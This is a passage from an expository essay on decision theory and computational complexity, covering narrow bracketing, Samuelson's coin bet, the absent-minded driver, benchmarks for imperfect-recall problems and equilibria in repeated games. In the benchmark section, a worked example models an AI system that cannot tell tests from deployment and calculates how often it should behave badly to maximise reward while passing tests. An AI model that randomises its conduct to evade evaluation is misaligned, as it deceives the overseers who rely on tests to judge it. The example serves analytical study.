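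For a causal decision theorist, it also matters why the chance changes. If a lapse would destroy the confidence the person needs to stay sober, abstaining tonight helps cause later abstinence. But if they were going to give in tomorrow anyway, drinking tonight is only bad news about their character, as petting the kitten was bad news about the parasite. Either way, Ainslie's drinker, unlike McClennen's resolute chooser, abstains because they now prefer to, taking the later evenings into account.

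Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested the idea in 2001. They gave students five weekly choices between a smaller amount of money straight away and a larger amount a week later. Students took the larger amounts substantially more often when they chose for all five weeks at once, and the effect was greater when the reward was pizza. Suggesting to students that their present choice was a good guide to their later ones had a smaller effect in the same direction. The suggestion is the better test of Ainslie's account, because a student who chooses for all five weeks at once has made a commitment and no longer needs a precedent.

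Thinking about the series can also backfire. Other psychologists found that people showed less self-control when they saw a choice as the first of several similar ones and could choose differently later. If people expect to be good next time, the present choice seems less important.

### One bet or a hundred

People can also judge a risk differently when they consider choices together. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson recalls offering some colleagues a bet on a coin toss. They would win $200 if they called it correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One colleague refused because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would take 100 such bets.

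One bet has an average gain of $50 and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread around the average, of $150. For 100 bets, the average gain is 100 times as large, at $5,000, but the standard deviation is only ten times as large, at $1,500. The colleague would lose money overall only if he won 33 or fewer of the 100 tosses, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,300.

Samuelson nevertheless considered the answer a mistake and proved a theorem to show why. Suppose a person who maximises expected utility would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they could reach during the series. After 99 tosses, they would rather skip the last one, however the first 99 had gone. They therefore prefer 99 bets to 100 and, by the same reasoning, 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The small chance of a loss doesn't affect this argument, because the losses could be very large. Samuelson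 points out that few people would accept a 51% chance of winning $1 million with a 49% chance of losing the same amount, although they would probably come out ahead.

He thought his colleague had confused adding risks with dividing them. An insurance company that insures more ships without adding owners increases the amount its owners could lose. It makes each owner safer by dividing the risks among more owners. The colleague could have reduced his risk in a similar way by asking for 100 bets of $2 against $1. Together, these have the same average gain as the single large bet and a tenth of the standard deviation.

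The proof is correct, but hardly anyone could meet its condition of refusing the single bet at every level of wealth. Samuelson warns in a footnote that a long series may be worth taking if the single bet becomes acceptable at higher levels of wealth. If each extra dollar is worth no more to a person than the last, someone who refuses the bet must value a dollar less than half as much after winning $200 as after losing $100. If they refuse it at every level of wealth, the value of a dollar to them must more than halve with every $300 they gain, and after $3,000 it must be less than a thousandth of what it was. Such a person would turn down a coin toss that might lose them $600, even for a chance to win a billion dollars. But if utility is the logarithm of wealth, as economists often assume, anyone with more than $200 should accept even the single bet.

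So the declining value of money is a poor explanation of why the colleague refused. His own explanation was that losses hurt more than gains please. Suppose he counts each dollar of loss four times as heavily as a dollar of gain, and applies this to the total result of all the bets he is considering. One bet is worth −100 to him, two are worth −50, three are worth 37.5, and 100 are worth about 5,000. This fits his answers, including his refusal to take just two bets, which Samuelson also reports.

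If the colleague thinks this way, it makes sense for him to take 100 bets, and his refusal of a single bet is harder to defend. Over a lifetime, people make many decisions about modest risks, such as whether to insure a phone or buy an extended warranty on a washing machine. Someone who turns down each favourable risk because they might lose a little gives up the kind of package that the colleague was keen to accept.

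### Two choices on one sheet of paper

The disadvantage of judging choices separately is easiest to see when someone faces them together. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants saw two decisions on the same sheet and knew that both would count towards their pay.

- In the first, they chose between a sure gain of £2.40 (A) and a 25% chance of gaining £10 (B).
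- In the second, they chose between a sure loss of £7.50 (C) and a 75% chance of losing £10 (D).

Many people play safe with gains but gamble to avoid a sure loss, which leads them to choose A and D. Together, A and D give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. B and C give a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50, which is the same gamble with an extra 10p whatever happens.

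Of the 53 people who played for these stakes, 28% chose A and D. Rabin and Weizsäcker showed another 45 people the four combinations with the amounts already added up, and none chose A and D. In a survey of the American public with imaginary stakes of up to $1,000, the share fell from 66% to 6% when people saw the combined amounts. Arithmetic skill made little difference to whether people considered the decisions together.

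Nobody was predicting these choices and the two gambles were independent, so the decisions were connected only because their outcomes added up to a single sum of money. The value of a safe £2.40 to someone can depend on what else they might win or lose, so maximising each decision separately needn't maximise the whole. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that almost anyone who judges gambles separately can make this mistake. The exceptions are people whose aversion to a gamble stays the same when the same amount of money is added to every outcome.

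Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that people judged the choices separately in about 89% of cases. The figure depends on a model in which everyone has the same attitude to risk, but they found that allowing for different attitudes still didn't support the view that most people consider their choices together. Judging choices separately can't explain every error, though. In another of their examples, 29% of people chose a combination that was certain to be worse even when they saw the totals, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they don't know why.

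### Good reasons and excuses

Whether a bet belongs to a series depends on whether the other bets will really come, and whether the person can afford to wait for them. Suppose someone has only $100 and takes Samuelson's bet whenever they can cover the loss. Let $r$ be the probability that they eventually lose everything if the offers never stop. They go broke at once with probability 1/2. Otherwise they have $300 and must lose $100 overall three times to go broke, so

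$$r = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}r^3,$$

which gives $r \approx 0.62$. Someone who starts with $1,000 goes broke with a probability of only 0.8%. The second person can treat a loss as one bad result among many. The first can't, and if going broke would cost them their home, they have a good reason to refuse a bet that would be worth taking as part of a longer series.

A person deciding whether to break a habit once needs to know whether this choice will change later ones. A runner with a fever need not worry much that missing a day will end the habit. "Run every day unless ill" is about as easy to keep as "run every day", because the runner can't usually produce a fever to get out of running. "Run every day unless tired" is a much weaker rule, since the exception could apply on almost any evening. For the same reason, a drinker can more easily keep a rule with an exception for birthdays than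 one with an exception for hard days at work.

Someone who uses the overall value of their choices to justify one that makes the total worse is making an excuse. For example, a person who gives a tenth of their income to charity might feel entitled to leave a restaurant without paying. Their conduct over the year may well do more good than harm, but it would be better still if they gave the same amount and paid for dinner. If they could pay without changing anything else they do, their other choices give them no reason not to.

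"I'll start tomorrow" is a subtler excuse, because one more evening of drinking may matter little if the person stops the next day. But they are counting on stopping tomorrow, and drinking tonight does nothing to bring that about and may make it less likely. How often they have said the same thing before, and what they did the next day, is better evidence of whether they will stop than how determined they feel tonight.

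## Why the best policy is hard to compute for a single agent

The examples so far were small enough that a few lines of algebra gave the best policy. An agent with more to observe and decide may have no practical way to find its best policy, even if it accepts every argument for following that policy. The difficulty of the search depends less on the number of policies than on what the agent knows each time it chooses.

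### How many policies there are

Suppose a doctor has the results of ten tests, each positive or negative, and must decide whether to operate. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations of results, and a policy specifies whether to operate for each one. There are therefore $2^{1024}$ policies, a number with 309 digits, compared with about 80 digits for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

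The doctor doesn't have to compare every policy, because she can consider each set of results separately, as with the walker's forecasts. That takes 1,024 comparisons, or just one if she waits for the results. This shortcut works as long as she can see all the results when she decides and nobody acts on a prediction of her policy.

Now suppose two doctors each see five of the results and can't talk to each other. One decides whether to operate, the other chooses between two drugs, and the right drug depends on whether the patient has the operation. Each doctor could see 32 different sets of results and so has $2^{32}$ possible policies, which makes $2^{64}$ pairs of policies. That is far fewer than $2^{1024}$, but the shortcut no longer works, because neither doctor can judge an act without knowing what the other would do after each set of results the other might see.

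If the surgeon's policy is fixed, the second doctor can find the best reply to it with 32 comparisons. To find the best pair of policies this way, they would have to repeat this for each of the surgeon's 4.3 billion policies, which a computer could do. With ten tests each, however, the surgeon would have $2^{1024}$ policies, and this time there would be no obvious way to avoid checking them all.

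Game theorists often treat such a team as one agent with imperfect recall, which knows some things when it makes one choice and other things when it makes the next. Software can forget in this orderly way, though people rarely do. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give the example of a driving assistant that takes over when a human driver makes a serious mistake. It must judge the driver's skill, but privacy rules forbid it to store anything about the driver. Another example is a recommendation system that runs on many phones, where each phone must choose what to show without communicating with the others.

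### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver shows how forgetting can change which policy is best. A driver has to leave the motorway at the second exit to get home. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1.

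A driver with a good memory would get 4. Without one, a driver who always leaves gets 0 and a driver who never leaves gets 1. He can do better by deciding at random. If he drives on with probability $p$ at each exit, his ex ante value is

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. He gets home only two times in nine, but that is enough to make up for the times he leaves too early. An agent that forgets nothing never needs to randomise, because it can do at least as well by always taking whichever act is better. The driver would like to take different acts at the two exits, and he can do so only by randomising.

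When he reaches an exit, he may wonder whether to stick to this policy. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two thirds of trips, so thirding gives him a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first and 2/5 that he is at the second. Leaving is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 2 if he is at the first exit, since he will follow his policy at the next one, and 1 if he is at the second, for an average of 1.6. Because the two options are worth the same, a causal reasoner is content to randomise.

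Suppose he keeps the same beliefs but, like an evidential reasoner, assumes that whatever probability he picks now will apply at both exits. The value of $p$ now seems to be

$$\tfrac{3}{5}(4p - 3p^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}(4 - 3p),$$

which is highest at $p = 1/3$. A driver who follows that policy gets only 1 on average. He has counted the longer trips twice, first by giving them extra weight in his beliefs and again by letting his choice affect both exits. Tewolde and colleagues therefore pair EDT with a different way of forming beliefs, generalised double halving, which counts each complete trip once. Every trip passes at least one exit, so reaching one tells the driver nothing, and he is back to maximising $4p - 3p^2$.

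### Policies that no single change improves

The driver has only one probability to choose. With two or more, an agent can get stuck, as the one who turned left twice did. Suppose that two people who can't communicate face the same payoffs: 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If they choose B with probabilities $x$ and $y$, the value is

$$V(x,y) = (1-x)(1-y) + 2xy = 1 - x - y + 3xy.$$

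When both people choose A, a switch by one of them doesn't help, and neither does a small change by both. If each chooses B a tenth of the time, the value falls from 1 to 0.83. It keeps falling until each chooses B a third of the time, and it doesn't rise above 1 until each does so more than two thirds of the time.

If the pair start with random probabilities and keep adjusting them slightly in whichever direction raises the value fastest, they end up at A and A two times in nine. If twenty such pairs did this independently, they would all reach B and B only 0.7% of the time. Together, the twenty pairs have about a million policies that no single change improves, and only one of them is best.

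Each pair could escape by trying to switch together. But if thirty people all have to switch before anything improves, they may have to test every combination of changes, and there are more than a billion.

Anyone who can read the payoffs will tell everyone to choose B. Forgetting one's own acts is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because an agent that knows its policy can often work out what it did. In their 2026 paper on decisions under imperfect recall, Tewolde and colleagues note that fast methods exist for A-loss recall, in which an agent's memory failures all come from forgetting its own acts. An agent that forgets what it has observed is worse off, because it can't work out its observations from its policy.

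### Turning a logic puzzle into a memory problem

In all these examples, the ex ante value is a polynomial, a sum of terms that multiply probabilities together. This is true in general, because the probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities of the acts and chance events that lead to it. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show that, conversely, one can construct a decision problem whose ex ante value is any given polynomial.

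For example, take the polynomial $2x^2y - 3xyz$, with each variable between 0 and 1. Somebody tosses a fair coin without showing the agent. On heads, they ask it question X twice and question Y once, and pay it 4 if it says yes every time. On tails, they ask X, Y and Z once each, and charge it 6 if it says yes every time. The agent never remembers the earlier questions. If it says yes to X, Y and Z with probabilities $x$, $y$ and $z$, its expected payoff is half of $4x^2y$ minus half of $6xyz$, which is the polynomial above. The best policy is to say yes to X and Y and no to Z, which is worth 2.

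Finding the best policy is therefore the same task as finding the global maximum of a polynomial. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1992 that a single agent with perfect recall can find its best policy in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the decision tree. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard with imperfect recall.

Tewolde and colleagues prove this with a reduction, which translates one problem into another so that a solution to the second also solves the first. They start from a logic puzzle, 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. A computer can check a proposed answer quickly by going through the clauses, but nobody knows a method that finds an answer quickly for every formula. A fast method for 3SAT would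 also give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

To turn a formula into a decision problem, someone picks one of its clauses at random and asks the agent whether each of the clause's three variables is true. The agent doesn't see the clause and forgets each question before the next. It scores 1 if its answers make the clause true and 0 otherwise.

The agent can't tell which clause a question about x came from, so it must follow the same rule for x every time. A deterministic policy is therefore a choice of true or false for every variable, and it is worth 1 exactly when that choice makes every clause true. Randomising doesn't help the agent reach 1. So a fast method for finding best policies would solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly. If the agent could see the clause, it could choose answers that make that clause true and always get 1.

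Settling for nearly the best policy doesn't necessarily make the task easy. An agent that answers at random gets a clause of three different variables wrong only if all three answers are wrong, so it averages 7/8. That is 1/8 short of a perfect score. According to Tewolde and colleagues' later paper, for any fixed margin below 1/8, it is NP-complete to tell whether an agent can reach a target value or must fall short of it by at least that margin. (NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.)

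Even an agent with only one rule to choose can face an NP-hard problem. Suppose it uses that rule to name one of 100 people in the morning and again in the evening, when it has forgotten the morning. It scores 1 if it names two people who know each other, and 0 if it names two strangers or the same person twice. A theorem that Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved in 1965 implies that the best policy is to find the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else and name each member with equal probability. If the group has $k$ members, the expected score is $1 - 1/k$, which is 0.9 for a group of ten. Finding the largest such group is NP-hard.

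Finding the best policy for a team is NP-hard even when the team is just two people who want the same thing, see different information and each choose once from three acts. The two doctors' problem is close to this case.

NP-hardness describes how quickly the work grows in the worst cases as problems get larger. An agent with 20 yes-or-no questions has about a million deterministic policies, and a computer can try them all. An agent with 100 questions has about $10^{30}$, which is too many to try, although many problems of that size have structure that makes them easy to solve.

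### Settling for a policy that is stable

An agent that can't find the best policy can look for a stable one, which it would see no reason to depart from. In Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor, the causal advantage of an act was proportional to the slope of the ex ante value. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, under imperfect recall, the policies that no single causal deviation improves are exactly the first-order points of the polynomial, where no small permitted change raises the value at a positive rate. These are also called Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points. The agent can approach one by hill climbing, which means starting with any policy, then repeatedly calculating the slopes and taking a small step uphill.

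Another of their examples shows that a first-order point can be a poor solution. An agent chooses left, centre or right. If it goes left, it faces the same choice again without knowing that it has already made it, and a second left or centre ends the game. In all other cases, it makes a final choice between X and Y without knowing how it got there. Going left, then right, then choosing X has a payoff of 5. Going right at once and then choosing Y has a payoff of 1. Every other sequence has a payoff of 0.

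| Policy | Ex ante value | Can changing one act improve it? | Can changing the rule for one information set improve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, then X | 0 | No | Yes |
| Right, then Y | 1 | No | No |
| Left or right with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | No | No |

A causal reasoner whose policy is to choose centre sees no reason to change, because reaching the payoff of 5 requires departing from that policy twice. An evidential reasoner assumes that a change will apply whenever the same situation comes up, so they would switch to a mixture of left and right. But they can still get stuck on the policy of choosing right and Y, because moving from there to the best policy requires changing their choices in two situations at once.

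*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares how hard it is to find the three kinds of policy. The table gives its results for a single agent. Moderate precision means the time allowed may grow as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest improvement the agent is willing to overlook. High precision means the time may grow only with the number of digits in $\varepsilon$.

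| | Moderate precision | High precision |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| No new rule for one information set improves it | Fast | PLS-complete |
| No single act improves it | Fast | CLS-complete |

(The fast method in the second row requires a fixed limit on the number of acts in each situation.) Moderate precision is enough for many purposes. Hill climbing will find, in reasonable time, a policy on which no single act improves by more than 0.001, but getting the same guarantee to thirty decimal places might take extremely long.

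Every problem in the classes PLS (polynomial local search) and CLS (continuous local search) has a solution that a computer can reach by making one improvement after another, though this may take an enormous number of steps. The options are separate in PLS and vary continuously in CLS. CLS is also part of PPAD, the class that describes the search for equilibria in two-player games. A problem in CLS can't be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which most experts consider very unlikely. Finding a stable policy is therefore probably easier than finding the best one.

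Finding a *good* stable policy is hard. The best policy is itself stable, so deciding whether some stable policy reaches a given value is the same as deciding whether the best policy does, which is NP-hard.

### How the methods performed on 61 problems

These theorems are little guide to how often an agent would have difficulty computing the best policy in practice. In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published the first set of benchmark problems for imperfect recall and tried several methods on 61 of them, with decision trees ranging from 86 nodes to about 23 million.

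Some of the problems resemble the game Battleship, except that the player remembers hits and forgets misses. A medical system looking for blood donors might work like this if it had to delete what it learns about unsuitable people. Other problems are randomly generated. The rest concern AI systems that go through simulated tests before deployment and can't tell those tests from real use.

In a small example of the last kind, an AI system gets 10 for behaving badly once deployed and 1 for behaving well, and gets nothing if it behaves badly in a test. Suppose the testers run a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the system passes, a second with the same probability. If it behaves well with probability $g$, its value is

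$$V(g) = (10 - 9g)(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g^2).$$

Always behaving well is worth 1 and always behaving badly is worth 2. The best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth 2.43. Always behaving badly is still stable, because a system that behaves well just once will probably fail the other test. But hill climbing in small steps ends there only if $g$, the probability of behaving well, starts below about 2%, so a random start nearly always leads to the best policy.

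Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best answer if it finishes, finished on only 17 of the 61 problems, with a time limit of four hours for nearly all of them. It failed on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes and on other problems with more than about 20,000. It was slow even when it finished, taking 84 seconds on one Battleship-like problem with about 1,000 nodes that each of the hill-climbing methods solved in less than half a second.

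The standard hill-climbing method is gradient descent (the name comes from problems where the aim is to go down). Its weakness is that someone has to choose the step size. On the absent-minded driver's problem, starting from $p = 1/2$ with a step size of 1, it jumps to 1 and then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. With a step size of 0.1, it gets within 0.0024 of the right answer in 12 steps. With a step size of 0.001, it needs more than 1,400 steps to get that close.

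Regret matching avoids this choice. For each act, it keeps a running total of how much better the act looked than the mixture the agent was using, judged by the slopes. It then chooses acts in proportion to their positive totals. A variant called RM+ also resets any negative total to zero. Starting from the same point on the driver's problem, RM+ sets $p$ to 1, then 0.2, then 0.656, then 0.664, within 0.0024 of two thirds.

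The table shows how some of the methods did on the full set. Gurobi counts as finished when it proves that it has found the best policy, and the others when they reach a policy that is stable to within one part in a million.

| Method | Finished | Matched the highest value found by any method |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
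| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

AMSGrad, a version of gradient descent that adapts its steps to the slopes at earlier steps, finished most often. But Tewolde and colleagues gave it the best of 27 combinations of settings for each problem, and gave ordinary gradient descent the best of four step sizes. RM+ had nothing to tune, so its results are more impressive than the first column suggests. RM+ was also often much faster than gradient descent, taking 7 minutes instead of 45 on a simulation problem with about four million nodes.

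On most of the problems that Gurobi solved, the faster methods found policies just as good. But on a random problem with about 7,000 nodes, Gurobi spent 25 minutes finding a policy worth 0.53, while the faster methods converged within a few seconds on policies worth 0.49 or 0.50. On another with about 42,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time, but the best policy it had found was worth 0.69, compared with 0.65 for RM+ and 0.55 for gradient descent. Nobody knows how far the stable policies fall short on the largest problems, because the best policies for those problems haven't been found.

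Tewolde and colleagues also constructed problems on which all the hill-climbing methods do very badly. One of these amounts to answering yes or no up to twenty times without remembering earlier answers. If the agent says yes with probability $x$, its value is

$$V(x) = 10x^{20} - 2x^{10} + 0.1.$$

Always saying yes is worth 8.1 and always saying no is worth 0.1. But as $x$ rises from 0, the value falls until $x$ reaches about 0.79. An agent that starts at a random $x$ and adjusts it to increase the value therefore has a 79% chance of ending up with 0.1. Comparing the two ends of the range would work better here, but a problem with hundreds of information sets has far too many such combinations to check.

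### Planning from a short description

So far, this section has measured a problem's size by its decision tree, which spells out every possible sequence of acts and events. People usually start with a shorter description. Suppose a mechanic looks after a machine with a hidden fault that may get worse. Each day she either runs it or services it, and then hears either a normal noise or an odd one. The rules might fit on half a page, but there are about a million possible histories of acts and noises after ten days, and about a trillion after twenty. Backward induction through the whole tree soon becomes impractical, even though she forgets nothing.

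She doesn't need to remember every history separately, because her plans depend only on how likely the machine is to be in each state now. This helps a great deal in small problems, but with more hidden states, the number of different beliefs she might hold can grow almost as fast as the number of histories.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning under partial observation is PSPACE-complete when the number of days is limited. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The mechanic's problem is in PSPACE because she can work through the tree one branch at a time, erasing each before she starts the next. PSPACE includes everything in NP and probably much more.

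This difficulty gives her no reason to prefer act-by-act maximisation. To know whether to service the machine today, she has to know how well she could do afterwards, and working that out can be as hard as finding the whole policy. With perfect recall and no predictors, the best act is the one the best policy prescribes, and both can be too hard to compute.

Now suppose two mechanics look after connected machines and each hears only their own. Over ten days, each has 1,023 possible sequences of noises to plan for, including the empty sequence at the start. That gives each mechanic $2^{1023}$ deterministic policies. If they told each other every evening what they had heard, they could plan as one person. If they can't, probabilities about the machines aren't enough for either to choose the right act, because it also depends on how the other will respond to noises only the other has heard.

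Daniel Bernstein and colleagues showed in 2002 that this kind of decentralised planning is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and in decentralised planning even writing out a solution can take exponentially many lines. Some problems in NEXP provably have no fast method, so decentralised planning in general has none either. Most experts believe the same is true for the mechanic working alone, but nobody has proved it.

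### Whether results from 2026 change this

The argument from NP-hardness assumes that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. AI systems settled several old questions in this area in 2026, but P versus NP was still open in late November. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported talk of unpublished breakthroughs but still treated the problem as unsolved.

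The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption, has been refuted. It held that every method for 3SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$, and OpenAI announced a refutation at about the same time. An agent facing the clause game can therefore, in principle, find out whether a perfect score is possible in far fewer than $2^n$ steps when $n$ is large enough.

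If the exponent were $n/\log_2 n$, for instance, a formula with 1,000 variables would take about $2^{100}$ steps instead of $2^{1000}$, which is still too many for any computer. OpenAI's method is even less practical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every possibility unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is too large for any computer's memory. Researchers who used the hypothesis to estimate how long the hardest problems must take will need new arguments, but NP-hardness never depended on the hypothesis.

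In November, however, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP does not equal VNP, an algebraic relative of the claim that P does not equal NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P does not equal NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. He raised it to 96% after the new proof (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

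A proof that P does not equal NP would not settle whether highly precise stable policies are hard to find, because the problems in CLS could still be easy. A proof that P equals NP, if it came with a practical method, would let a forgetful agent find a policy as close to the best as it liked, as long as its decision tree was small enough to write down. The two mechanics would still have no fast way to plan in general, because the proof that decentralised planning has no such method doesn't depend on whether P equals NP.

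## Why the best policy is harder to compute when others respond

Unlike the two mechanics, who want the same thing, the people around an agent may have aims of their own. The agent's choice of policy can then change what they do, and it has to work out how. If it already knows their policies and those won't change, it only needs to find its best response. If it can commit first, it needs to know how they would respond to each possible commitment. If everybody chooses at once, each person's best policy depends on everyone else's, so nobody can treat the others' policies as fixed when choosing their own.

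Suppose an employer decides each day whether to trust an employee or inspect their work, and the employee decides whether to work or shirk. The employer's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Employee works | Employee shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Employer trusts | 6, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Employer inspects | 4, 2 | 2, 0 |

If the employer trusts, the employee should shirk. But if the employee shirks, the employer should inspect, which means the employee should work, and then the employer should trust again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in the only equilibrium both choose at random. If the employer inspects with probability $q$, working is worth $3-q$ to the employee and shirking is worth $5-5q$, and these are equal when $q = 1/2$. If the employee works with probability $w$, trusting is worth $6w$ to the employer and inspecting is worth $2+2w$, and these are equal when $w = 1/2$. The employer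 then gets 3 on average and the employee gets 2.5.

In a larger game, players may use only some of their acts. Once someone knows which acts each player uses, linear programming can quickly find the probabilities. (Linear programming maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums.) But if two players have 20 acts each, there are about a trillion pairs of sets to try, with one set in each pair for each player.

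### What PPAD-hardness means

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players can randomise. Searching for an equilibrium is therefore unlike solving a 3SAT puzzle, where the difficulty is finding out whether a solution exists. Halpern explains in *Computer Science and Game Theory* (2008) that finding an equilibrium can't be NP-complete unless NP equals co-NP.

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, for a reason that can be pictured with a building. The building has an enormous but finite number of rooms, each with at most one way in and one way out. Someone who starts in a room with a way out but no way in, and keeps walking, can never return to a room they have visited, so they must eventually reach a dead end. The problem is to find a dead end, or another room with no way in, given only a short set of rules for working out where any room's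 doors lead. Walking always works, but it may take longer than the age of the universe.

A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class PPAD. Building on work by Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved in 2006 that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players. Later results extended this to approximate equilibria and to games where every payoff is 1 or −1. Finding a *good* equilibrium is harder still. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a game has an equilibrium that gives every player at least a certain amount.

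### Two players can use threats instead

Repeating a game makes an equilibrium easier to compute when there are two players, because the folk theorem shows that the repeated game has many more equilibria. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) gives a fast method for finding one when players care about their long-run average payoff.

The method first finds the worst threat each side can make. An employer who always inspects can limit the employee to 2, and an employee who always shirks can limit the employer to 2. If the employer trusts and the employee works every day, they get 6 and 3 respectively, so both have something to lose. The employer can therefore trust until the employee shirks and then inspect for ever, while the employee works until the employer inspects and then shirks for ever. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, and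 both do better than in the one-day equilibrium.

We can find the harshest threat against a player without solving the circular problem, by assuming that the other player cares only about hurting them. This makes the game zero-sum, and linear programming solves such games quickly even when each side has hundreds of acts.

### A third player who profits from mistakes

With three players, finding the harshest threat is already hard, because the two who punish the third cannot coordinate their random choices. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) shows this with a map of $n$ countries. Each punisher names a country and one of three colours. The victim scores 1 for correctly guessing the country that one particular punisher named. The victim also scores 1 if the punishers contradict each other, by giving one country two colours or two neighbours the same colour.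 Finding out whether three colours are enough for the map is NP-hard, and the harshest threat depends on the answer. If three are enough, the punishers can agree on a colouring and each pick a country at random, which holds the victim to $1/n$. If not, the victim can always get at least $1/n + 1/(3n^2)$.

That alone wouldn't rule out another fast way to find an equilibrium, but the main result of Borgs and colleagues does, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast randomised method. They take any game and add a player called the kibitzer, after the onlooker who gives card players unwanted advice. In each round, the kibitzer names one player and suggests a different act. If that act would have earned the player more in the original game, the player pays the kibitzer the difference, and if it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player. There are no other payoffs.

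Suppose the employer trusts and the employee works. A kibitzer collects 5 − 3 = 2 for telling the employee to shirk, but pays 2 for telling the employer to inspect. If the employer and employee each choose between their two acts with equal probability, no suggestion earns the kibitzer anything on average.

The proof has three steps.

- Each original player can avoid an expected loss, by playing a best response to the others' probabilities. No suggestion can then improve on what they did.
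- The kibitzer can avoid one too, by always naming the first player and choosing suggestions with the same probabilities that this player uses.
- Payments only move between players, so the total is always zero. If nobody can be made to lose, everybody must get exactly zero in any equilibrium of the repeated game.

Now suppose that the original players were not in equilibrium in some round that they might reach. One of them could then have gained by switching. The kibitzer could name that player, collect a positive amount on average and play safe from then on, finishing above zero. This contradicts the last step, so the original players must be in equilibrium in every round that they might reach. Anyone who can solve the repeated three-player game can therefore find an equilibrium of any two-player game from the first round of the solution.

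Threats are useless in the three-player game because there is no surplus to withhold and no player's payoff can be pushed below zero. The folk theorem still holds, but the only payoffs it allows are zero for every player. Settling for an approximate equilibrium doesn't help much either. If the discount factor is 0.9 and no player can gain more than 0.001 per round on average by departing from their policy, the first round of play gives an equilibrium of the two-player game to within 0.03.

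Borgs and colleagues conclude that, under the same assumption about PPAD, no fast, general method of learning to play repeated games with three or more players is always a best response to others who use it. If one existed, letting copies of it play each other would be a fast way to compute equilibria. The methods that keep ordinary regret low are therefore not always best responses to others who use them, however sensible they look to each player separately.

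### Why it helps if the players are limited too

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept this proof but dispute its implications for players with limited computing power. They show that such players can find an approximate equilibrium quickly if secure public-key encryption exists.

The method relies on punishers who share a secret. Suppose two punishers each pick heads or tails while a victim names one of the two. The victim scores 0 if both punishers picked the side the victim didn't name, and 1 otherwise. If the punishers randomise independently, their best strategy is to toss fair coins, and the victim averages 3/4. If they both see a coin toss hidden from the victim, they can both pick the side it shows, and the victim averages only 1/2. Linear programming finds the best joint punishment quickly because the punishers' choices don't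 have to be independent.

The players have no private channel, so they must create the secret in full view. At first they all follow a fixed sequence of acts. If somebody departs from it, one punisher uses the next few moves to spell out a public key, and another sends back a random number encrypted with that key. Everyone sees these moves, but only the first punisher can decrypt the number. The punishers then use it to generate a long series of acts that look random to the victim, and punish the victim with these forever. The kibitzer's safe policy fails against such players because copying one player's probabilities doesn't reproduce the secret link between that player's acts and the other's.

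Borgs and colleagues require policies that run quickly, but they let a player who departs from a policy compute anything at all. Halpern and colleagues hold everybody to the same limit. This leaves fewer departures to rule out, since an equilibrium requires that no player could gain by departing. With unlimited computing power, a player facing punishment could crack the key that hides the other players' plans, foresee every punishment and escape. Halpern and colleagues also let players remember private information between rounds. In Borgs and colleagues' model, players work out each move afresh from the public history, so they have nowhere to keep a private key.

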